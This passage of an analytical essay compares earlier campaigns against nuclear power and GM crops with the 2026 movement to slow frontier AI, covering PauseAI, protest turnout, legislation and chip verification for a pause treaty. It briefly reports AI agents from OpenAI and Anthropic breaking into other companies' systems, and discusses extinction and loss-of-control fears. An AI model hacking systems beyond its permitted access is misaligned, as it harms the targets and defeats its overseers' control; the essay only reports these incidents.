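Campaigns generally did better when one institution or a few could block what they opposed than when they needed several to agree. Five European governments could block a GM crop, one court could stop Golden Rice, and one county on Long Island could keep a finished reactor closed. The nuclear freeze, by contrast, needed the agreement of the House, the Senate, the president and Moscow. The GM labeling campaign shows the limits of this advantage. Vermont could require labels without the other states, but food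 companies needed only one act of Congress to override all the states.

Keeping a technology out was also easier than removing it, as Kolb found for nuclear power. European shops gave up GM ingredients within three years of the first shipments, and Golden Rice had barely been planted when the court acted. American critics of GM crops began campaigning after farmers had planted them widely, and settled for asking for labels. Germany did close working reactors, but this took decades and cost the government about €2.4 billion in compensation.

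Victories written into law did not always last longer than informal ones. Vermont's law, for example, survived for less time than Europe's informal halt. The most durable results came when companies made other plans. German utilities let their nuclear staff go and no longer want the reactors back, and BASF moved its plant research to North Carolina. Companies can still return to a technology if it becomes profitable enough, as it has for the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

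Accidents and food scares helped campaigners in both nuclear power cases and in Europe's dispute over GM crops. Nothing comparable preceded Vermont's labelling law or the Philippine court order, so a trigger event is useful but not essential.

These patterns are less certain because all six campaigns achieved something. Belgium, Britain, Canada and Japan also had anti-nuclear movements, but Kolb found no reactor that any of them had prevented by 1986. Some of those movements may have had the same advantages as the campaigns in the table and failed anyway.

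## The movement to slow frontier AI in 2026

PauseAI, an international group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, held its largest rally so far on 21 November 2026. About 1,000 people came, fewer than were jailed for protesting against the Seabrook reactor in 1977. Several other groups want to restrain the AI companies. Some campaigners fear that people will lose control of AI altogether, while others object to its present effects on jobs, artists, children or the places where companies build data centres.

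### Campaigners who fear losing control of AI

In 2023 Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Their group, PauseAI, had chapters in 15 countries by August 2026, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). Its members fear that companies will build AI more capable than people and be unable to control it, and that everyone could die as a result. They want governments to agree on a global pause and to set up an international agency that would decide when companies could safely build stronger systems. Production of AI chips is highly concentrated, so PauseAI thinks governments could enforce such an agreement.

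PauseAI UK set out its finances and plans in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 appeal for donations. The chapter spends about £100,000 a year on staff and activities. Its director, Joseph Miller, used to run it largely alone but now has a deputy and several committed volunteers, some of whom have started local groups. Volunteers give a standard talk on AI risk, ask to meet their MPs and arrange transport to protests. The chapter is campaigning for a law that would make AI developers liable for harm, which it thinks Parliament could realistically pass soon.

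PauseAI trains volunteers at events called PauseCon. About 60 people attended the first, in London in June 2025, and 107 attended a three-day event there in 2026, according to PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026*. A participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, mentions organisers who recruited at festivals and kept going back to their elected representatives. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years.

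Two other groups have similar fears. Stop AI opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and Stop the AI Race has held small rallies in San Francisco. A few activists have tried hunger strikes. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, after attending a short PauseAI protest that he thought was too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressing a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

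### Campaigners moved by present harms

Pull the Plug began in Britain in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies in which ordinary people would discuss and make legally binding decisions on how companies should develop AI. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and environmental damage among the group's complaints. The list does not mention superintelligence or a pause in AI development.

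In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded the nonprofit Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. It organised the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October to demand a halt to AI development and new laws from Congress. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* at first named 18 partner groups, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement. Irreplaceable later listed 22. Its appeal combined careers, "backyards", privacy and survival in one sentence. It also cited the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York as a model and claimed that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", which gives the rally too much credit.

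Many people oppose AI without belonging to any of these groups. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists' campaigns over copyright and creative control. Residents of Mumbai and Visakhapatnam have protested against huge data centres that they fear will use up water and electricity. The Tech Workers Coalition helped employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter win contract terms that protect them from being replaced by AI. These demands are narrower than a global pause, and a single employer or local authority can meet them.

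The two camps have worked together. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past AI companies' offices near King's Cross in London, with roughly equal numbers from each group. PauseAI called on the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly (PauseAI, 2026), while Pull the Plug's spokesperson complained that politicians were letting AI "hurt children" without asking the public. Marchers interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* often mentioned data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators worried that AI was copying their work and replacing them. Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears in small groups, where the organisers welcomed disagreement.

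Stop the AI Race also joined the October walkout, and one of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at the San Francisco rally. These alliances depend on a demand broad enough for every group to support, such as slowing AI down, and they have not produced a common policy. PauseAI wants an international agreement on the most powerful systems, while Pull the Plug wants the public to decide how companies and governments use AI.

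### How many people turned out

Most AI protests have been tiny, including some held after the subject reached the front pages.

| Date | Event | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 |
| June 2025 | PauseAI protest at Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen, or about 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London | About 300 at its peak |
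| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole of 28 February, including the discussions. The figure for the September rally, held outside a software conference, comes from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

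KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the October walkout reached 50 American cities and campuses, but the number of sites is a poor guide to turnout. If each site had drawn only two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reports that students around Boston had planned a mass walkout, so some sites probably drew more.

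The figure for 21 November comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), which does not name the city or explain who counted. It is less certain than the San Francisco figures, where local journalists reported from the scene.

Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised the march of 5 December, which went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans a large data centre, according to Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026). A local councillor feared for the water supply after a severe drought, and a student spoke about graduating into unemployment.

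PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. A commenter on its appeal objected that half of February's 300 marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Counting only people who wanted a pause, the commenter put turnout at four protests since late 2023 at about 20, 20, 40 and 150. By the commenter's count, turnout still doubled about every nine months on average, although nearly all the growth came between the last two protests.

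The November rally was larger than expected from either version of the trend. If turnout had kept doubling every seven months after February, 300 marchers would have become about 710 by 21 November, and 150 would have become about 360. A turnout of 1,000 suggests that recruitment sped up, if the count is right and the rally was comparable to the London march.

### Was the July break-in a trigger event?

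If the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a trigger event, people should have started joining the campaigns soon afterwards. Irreplaceable, a coalition of unions and national organisations, launched in August, but such coalitions usually take months to arrange, so its founders may have begun before the break-in.

The movement's clearest surge in support came in September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon posted about leaving Anthropic. The same day, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Ten days later, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign "in recent days". Foot attributed the sign-ups to both the extinction warnings and stories about AI agents hacking companies.

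Miller gave most of the credit to Coxon. The group had grown steadily for three years, he told Foot, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The timing supports him, because sign-ups had not surged like this in the weeks after the July break-in. But the hacking stories had continued. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). People who had just read about these break-ins may have found Coxon's warning more believable.

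The break-in therefore probably made the public more receptive, but Coxon's resignation was the trigger event. Comparing answers to the same poll question from before July and after September would help to test this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveys the public about AI every two years. In 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This shows support for regulation before the events of 2026, but the question was not about a pause, and the next survey is not due until 2027.

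Signing up online is also much easier than protesting. Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned, and campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in mid-September, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports. But only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally nine days after Coxon's post. Even if just 20,000 people had joined PauseAI's campaign by November, a rally of 1,000 would equal one in 20 of them.

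### Political results so far

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily halt advanced AI development. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

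The dates limit how much credit campaigners can claim for the bill. Sanders and Casar acted five days before Coxon resigned and almost seven weeks before the walkout, so neither event can explain it. Irreplaceable was only weeks old. Earlier campaigning may have encouraged the sponsors, but the July break-in or the concerns of their own voters may have done so instead. The walkout could still give other members of Congress a reason to support the bill.

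Politicians have responded more visibly to people inside the companies than to marchers. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Chris Murphy urged the public to read a warning about the race between AI companies. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. PauseAI had demanded something similar from chief executives in February, but Amodei wrote this four days after one of his own researchers resigned publicly. In Britain Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI, but she did not announce a law.

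PauseAI UK can more plausibly claim credit for some smaller results. In August 2025 it published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed to this decision, but the company could have planned it anyway.

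PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. It hoped this would help win amendments to a cybersecurity bill. The commenter who had questioned its growth figures asked how many MPs had used the drafts, and recalled hearing that only one or two had attended the group's film screening in Parliament two months earlier. The group clearly helped to bring about the debate, but it is harder to show that the debate changed government policy.

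Ministers can overrule local opponents of data centres. In east London, residents and the borough council objected to a development on Brick Lane that included a data centre. A speaker at the December march said the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had disregarded them. Her decision resembles the pre-emption of Vermont's food labelling law, though she overrode only one planning decision. In Devon, hundreds of people have attended public meetings against XLinks' plan.

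### Opponents, and the threat at OpenAI

The AI industry has far more money than the campaigners. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of American political funds, launched with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. Its initial funding was several hundred times PauseAI UK's annual budget, though the two work in different countries and American election campaigns cost much more than marches in London.

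Some critics say the alarm is not genuine. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, dismissed that month's protests as staged. Others think talk of extinction is a marketing ploy to make AI products sound more powerful. PauseAI's leaders reply that many prominent scientists share their fears. The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why a researcher gave up a job at Anthropic to accuse the company of recklessness.

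Fear of violence is a more serious problem for the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had allegedly made a threat. Early reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned all violence. PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law, and Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes its movement as non-violent. At the December march, police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

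These rules help the groups answer charges of extremism, but they bind only members. As more people believe that AI may soon kill everyone, organisers will find it harder to know who is acting in the movement's name.

### Should the campaign become a mass movement?

PauseAI UK argues that only large numbers of organised citizens can overcome industry lobbying. It expects most recruits to join because of advances in AI, since people differ in how much evidence they need before they start to worry, and each advance convinces a few more. It sees its task as having local groups, training and a clear demand ready for them.

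Its appeal describes two ways this could work. In one, 10,000 volunteers act like a trade lobby, with 20 in every constituency ready to write to their MP and turn up for meetings. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers.) In the other, protests keep growing until an AI disaster frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK then calls a march of one million, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

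The second plan depends heavily on the disaster. Starting from 1,000 people, a movement that doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million. The commenter guessed that there was a 50% chance of growth continuing at that rate, a 10% chance of a large enough warning shot and a 10% chance that the government would then act, which gives a 0.5% chance of all three. This may be too pessimistic, because a bad enough accident could bring out huge crowds even if growth had slowed. But the commenter also pointed out that those crowds might have gathered without PauseAI. The commenter still thought the group deserved funding.

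Campaigners who prefer to work quietly with governments and companies helped to shape the European Union's AI Act and worked in the British institute that tests new models. But some of their gains proved fragile. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Supporters of mass campaigning think such policies need public backing to survive.

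Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that movements benefit from a variety of tactics. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, but they drew attention to the issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers also warned that violence can discredit a whole movement.

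The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement. He expects simplistic slogans to dominate it and lead to unworkable proposals, and he fears that politicians will associate careful researchers with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, thinks an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use. A year later, protesters at the walkout rally outside OpenAI carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

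That does not prove Nguyen right, since the same rally demanded a freeze. But a government could respond to such a coalition by limiting data centres' water use while companies kept building stronger models. PauseAI UK thinks its name protects its demand from being diluted in this way, because anyone who joins will notice what it wants.

The movement also risks becoming partisan. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, believes a pause is popular with Americans of all parties and wants to avoid the polarisation that developed over climate change. The partners in the October walkout, such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, come largely from the left. They bring experienced organisers and large mailing lists, but may make it harder to recruit conservatives.

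Miller takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly and combined popular pressure with lobbying in Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, twenty years after the abolitionists formed their committee, but many of PauseAI's supporters do not think they have that long.

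## Which lessons hold for AI, and which do not

Earlier campaigners tried to stop physical things such as missiles, reactors and fields of maize. Frontier AI also depends on physical things, mainly chips and data centres, but a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Lessons about winning over politicians therefore apply to AI better than lessons about blocking a technology in one place.

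### Allies, accidents and timing

Public support achieves little without allies in power. Most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze and did not get one, while opponents of GM crops stopped approvals with the help of a few European governments. In 2023 Harrison thought a lack of political allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause. Campaigners have since gained some allies in Congress, but too few to pass a law. Allies are also harder to identify on AI. A minister who feared reactors usually wanted fewer of them, but a minister who fears powerful AI may want to build it before China does. Campaigners therefore need allies who want to slow AI as well as fear it.

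Accidents can help groups that already have a plan, as Fukushima helped German campaigners who had a phase-out law to return to. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident alarmed people inside and outside the AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), and by the end of the month more than 1,100 of the companies' employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The statement focuses on AI that automates AI research and does not mention the break-in, so many employees might have signed even without it.

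Waiting for a worse accident would be a poor strategy. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. By the time the first large accident happens, it could be too late to learn from it. Campaigners should still have a bill drafted before the next incident, because a frightened minister will probably choose from the plans already available.

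Stopping a technology is easier before anyone has spent much on it. Denmark gave up nuclear power before it had built a plant. Harrison also cites a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers planned a trial run in northern Sweden that would release no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, wrote an open letter against it. About a month later a Harvard committee put the test on hold, and it never took place. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did most of the research.

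That opportunity has gone, but the money already spent is less of an obstacle than it looks. A closed reactor produces nothing to sell, whereas an AI company that stopped training stronger models could still use its chips to serve customers with its existing ones. It would, however, lose the profits it expected from better models, which may be most of what its investors paid for.

### Local vetoes and state laws

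Suffolk County kept a finished reactor closed, and five governments could block GM crops for the whole European Union. Local opponents of AI have much less power. They can stop a data centre, but Stanford HAI (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, and a company that loses one site can look for another. A model does not have to be trained near its users. Local opposition may protect a district's water or raise the industry's costs, but it is unlikely to stop frontier AI.

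The closest equivalent of Europe's blocking minority is in the chip industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that the factories need, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, and three firms produce the specialised memory. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could hold up production for everyone, but the US would press it hard not to, and Taiwan depends on American support for its defence.

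Vermont's food labelling law is a closer guide to American politics, because Congress overrode it and could do the same to state AI laws. State limits on training could also drive companies elsewhere, and Harrison expects that they would respond to strict rules in California by moving to Texas. A state law on which models companies may sell to its residents would be harder to escape, but would provoke a stronger campaign for Congress to override it. State campaigns are still worth running, as Vermont's was, if organisers treat a federal law as the likely result and prepare to negotiate over it.

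### What to demand

The nuclear freeze campaign grew because its demand was simple and applied to both superpowers. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's research institute has proposed a similarly mutual pause in AI development, which would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

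A demand that both sides stop will probably win support for an AI pause, as it did for the nuclear freeze, but politicians can back such a demand while still voting to build more at home. Many members of the House voted for both the freeze and the MX missile. A politician today could support a pause with China and vote for more data centres in the same week. Campaigners can reduce this weakness by also asking for something their own government can do alone, such as paying for inspection technology or reporting where chips are.

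ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that AI company employees had urged the government to slow AI down, but in their statement they asked only for the tools to do so. Governments could meet this weaker demand, reassure the public and never use the tools, much as the House passed a nuclear freeze resolution that stopped no weapons.

Bans can also stay in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. Europe wrote its GM rules for crops with foreign genes, but later applied them to gene-edited plants, which often had none. AI Impacts suggests that such rules last because the public blames regulators when something they approved does harm, but rarely when refusing approval leads to deaths.

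An AI ban could also become too permissive over time. Many proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model, so a fixed limit would let more of them through each year. It might still block large models that had turned out to be safe. Lawmakers would need to give somebody the power to raise or lower the limit. A fixed date for reviewing the law would help, but it would also give the industry a deadline for organising its repeal.

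### Users and money

More than a billion people use AI, whereas the first GM foods offered European shoppers at most a slightly lower price. Many people would oppose a campaign that seemed to threaten their chatbots. A halt to stronger models would leave the existing ones working, but users would lose potentially valuable improvements. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would help to cure cancer and might help to eradicate tropical diseases, but he also spoke of "immense and grave risks".

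Consumer pressure is also less promising than it was against GM food, where supermarkets could buy non-GM soya instead. Harrison notes that the chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, once it expected to profit from substitutes. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that its makers would rather sell. Harrison also doubts that boycotts would stop companies that accept losses now in the hope of profits later. A boycott might improve one company's safety policy, because customers can easily switch to another company's model, but that switch would do little to slow the industry.

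The sums invested in AI are far larger than in the earlier cases. *The axis of US decline* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest $5.3 trillion from 2025 to 2030. American utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they had cancelled by the end of 1982. Inflation accounts for only a small part of that difference. AI companies also expect to keep more of the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power saves lives, but a utility cannot charge people for the illnesses they avoid.

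All this gives the AI industry more reason and more money to fight restrictions. It also makes the industry easier to supervise, because a few companies own most of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five of them held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Copying and the rivalry with China

A government can locate a reactor and close it, but it cannot recall an AI model once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of one Chinese company's models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months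 for most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

Copying AI models is less of a problem for a halt to frontier development than for limits on use, because a person can run a copied model on far fewer chips than a company needs to train a stronger one. Strict limits on using AI could push people towards copies that nobody monitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests offering cheap access to models on monitored computers. This would let auditors see more of the activity, though people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

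How far China is behind depends on what one measures. Epoch AI puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat one of Anthropic's recent flagship models in a popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the American lead might have collapsed. But in the government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the latest frontier models on hacking tasks. China is further behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. Smuggled chips may make up a third of the Chinese total.

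American politicians have good reason to worry that if the United States stopped AI development alone, China would overtake it. Reagan's officials made the same argument against the nuclear freeze, when the American and Soviet arsenals were closer to equal than American and Chinese stocks of AI chips are now. A mutual halt would answer the worry if each country could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

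### What inspectors could check

American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, but satellites can't detect AI models, so most proposals for an AI treaty would have inspectors count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes gathering almost all AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off.

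Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

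The draft treaty would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. The smallest of these would be far too small for satellites to find, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and companies' declarations. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

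Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for. AI Impacts warns that one training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work and check whether the results match. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, urge governments to start tracking chips now and to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military bases, where inspections would be much harder. Nobody has tested such a system between two rival powers.

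A secret breach could also succeed faster than a secret missile programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so two years later it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to find a breach more and more quickly, at a rising cost. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both countries would gain from keeping the agreement for about 19 months, or almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. These periods depend on invented values for winning and losing the race. Whatever those values are, a pause becomes harder to enforce as unused computing power builds up, unless the treaty also limits new chips.

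### An example of displacement

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country with 70% of the world's frontier computing capacity halts AI development alone, and its rivals have the other 30%. Without the halt, the country would have reached some new level of AI in 12 months. Its rivals are six months behind, so they have 18 months of work left at the leader's speed.

If speed is proportional to capacity and the rivals pool theirs, they move at three-sevenths of the leader's speed. They need 18 × 7/3 = 42 months, so the halt delays the new level by 30 months.

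If companies respond by moving half of the halted capacity abroad, the rivals have 65% of the total and need 18 × 70/65, or about 19.4 months, which shrinks the delay to 7.4 months. If the leader's engineers also take its latest methods with them, the rivals no longer start six months behind, and the delay is less than a month.

More chips may not raise speed in proportion, however. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. The last column uses that assumption:

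| What happens after the halt | Rivals' capacity | Delay if speed is proportional to capacity | Delay if four times the capacity doubles speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work moves | 30% | 30 months | 15.5 months |
| Half the capacity moves | 65% | 7.4 months | 6.7 months |
| Half moves, and rivals get the leader's methods | 65% | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |

Real rivals would not pool all their chips, which would lengthen the delay, but growth in their capacity would shorten it. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips made after the halt would account for about 70% of the world's total within a year. The halting country would therefore need to control where new chips went, which matters more than whether companies could ship old ones abroad.

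A one-country halt would be most useful as a short pause that gives governments time to reach an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that American companies could use their lead to stop while governments negotiated and developed ways to check on one another. If the halt ended without an agreement, companies could restart with more chips than before and advance very quickly. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause can still reduce the total risk, but one that begins late in a period of rapid progress increases it.

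### Less time, and allies inside the companies

German campaigners took 25 years to win an agreed phase-out of nuclear power. Gan's model uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. The change may take longer, but even several times that period would be too short to build a new party and bring it into government. The fastest earlier successes, such as Europe's halt in GM approvals and Reagan's offer of arms talks, took about two years. In both cases campaigners pressed existing institutions and politicians, and AI campaigners will probably have to do the same.

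Many people who build AI share the campaigners' fears, an advantage the earlier movements mostly lacked. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the employees' statement on 28 July, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Monsanto's head of research did not ask governments for a way to slow GM crops, though the nuclear freeze campaign did have allies among former arms control officials.

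Politicians are likely to trust AI company employees on technical questions, and these employees know what an effective rule would have to cover. But they are still building stronger models, and their employers have an interest in rules that suit them. Campaigners can use the employees' testimony without letting them decide what the campaign asks for.

### Harrison's advice: injustice and allies

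Harrison advises AI campaigners to talk about injustice, because arguments about future risk rarely get people to protest. Opponents of the Harvard experiment told a simple story about indigenous people facing a rich university with money from Bill Gates, and GM protesters attacked Monsanto as "Monsatan". But AI groups tended to blame an arms race or capitalism in general. Harrison would rather they named the companies whose leaders admit that AI is dangerous and keep developing it.

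The September 2026 surge in sign-ups to PauseAI's campaign partly supports this, because Jacob Coxon blamed the leading AI companies in his resignation post as well as warning of extinction. A warning about risk can evidently move people if they also learn from it who is responsible.

Anger at a company can spread to things that do not deserve it. Campaigners who distrusted Monsanto also fought Golden Rice, although it came from a public institute. AI campaigners could make the same mistake by treating a medical model like an attempt to build superintelligence. Calling AI company employees villains would also make it harder to work with those who are sympathetic.

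Harrison's other main recommendation is to find allies, starting with artists, who object to the same large models for copying their work. Some artists have since marched with PauseAI. Harrison is more doubtful about groups that campaign against biased algorithms, since some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Harrison advises against sabotaging chip supplies because it would frighten off volunteers and invite a government crackdown, but is more open to peaceful disruption of AI conferences. This advice seems right for a movement that many people still know little about.

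### Objections to the comparison

Some people think AI is too useful for anyone to hold back. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread in the end. Harrison replies that this can take a long time, as in the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727. Frontier AI is also easier to restrain because a handful of companies build it, whereas individual inventors developed many earlier general-purpose technologies.

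AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion from nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, all of which people resisted despite benefits worth billions of dollars. It attributes the resistance to strong social norms, especially when regulators enforce them, and finds that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. AI is no longer a young field, and thousands of researchers have built careers on it, so a taboo on the whole subject is unlikely. A norm against illegally training the most powerful models is more realistic.

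Opponents of nuclear reactors slowed the technology's development as well as its use, because engineers learned less when utilities built fewer plants. But AI companies may be able to develop dangerous systems without releasing them, so limits on products alone might not affect the most important work.

A list of successfully resisted technologies also leaves out those that people failed to stop, which tend to be ones that small groups can make cheaply and in secret. Training frontier AI models does not fit that description now, but it could come closer as computing requirements fall.

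Another objection is that these movements teach the wrong lessons because they were often wrong about the facts. Politicians who respond to the loudest fears may restrict the wrong thing, and a campaign that exaggerates will lose the support of experts it needs. The deaths from coal pollution in Germany show how much harm such mistakes can do. This is a reason to study the campaigns' side effects as closely as their tactics, but their experience with voting rules, pre-emption and weak resolutions is just as useful.

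Alarm could also speed up the race to build AI. If campaigners convince a government that AI will be powerful enough to threaten everyone, its generals may conclude that they must have it first. In Gan's model, both countries may race even when both would gain from an agreement, if each expects the other to race. A campaign that spoke only of AI's power might well make matters worse. Officials would have a reason to negotiate if campaigners also gave them evidence that China would lose from an uncontrolled system too, and that inspectors could catch a large breach of an agreement.

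Pethokoukis makes the broadest objection, that opponents of AI and data centres are repeating the harm done by blocking nuclear power. About 200 environmental groups have demanded a halt to new American data centres, and some of them also oppose the reactors that could supply them with clean electricity. He presents an imagined history of a United States with the thousand nuclear plants that officials once planned for 2000. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote this history, so it is not evidence of what would have happened. However, research on coal pollution supports his general point that blocking a useful technology can kill people.

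The comparison with AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives. The halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000. People who consider extinction a serious possibility will find that a low bar, unlike those who consider it fantasy. But a halt that only moved the work abroad might not reduce the danger at all. In Gan's model, some limits on the leading country's companies raised the risk to the world, because they let a less careful rival catch up just as the technology was becoming most dangerous.
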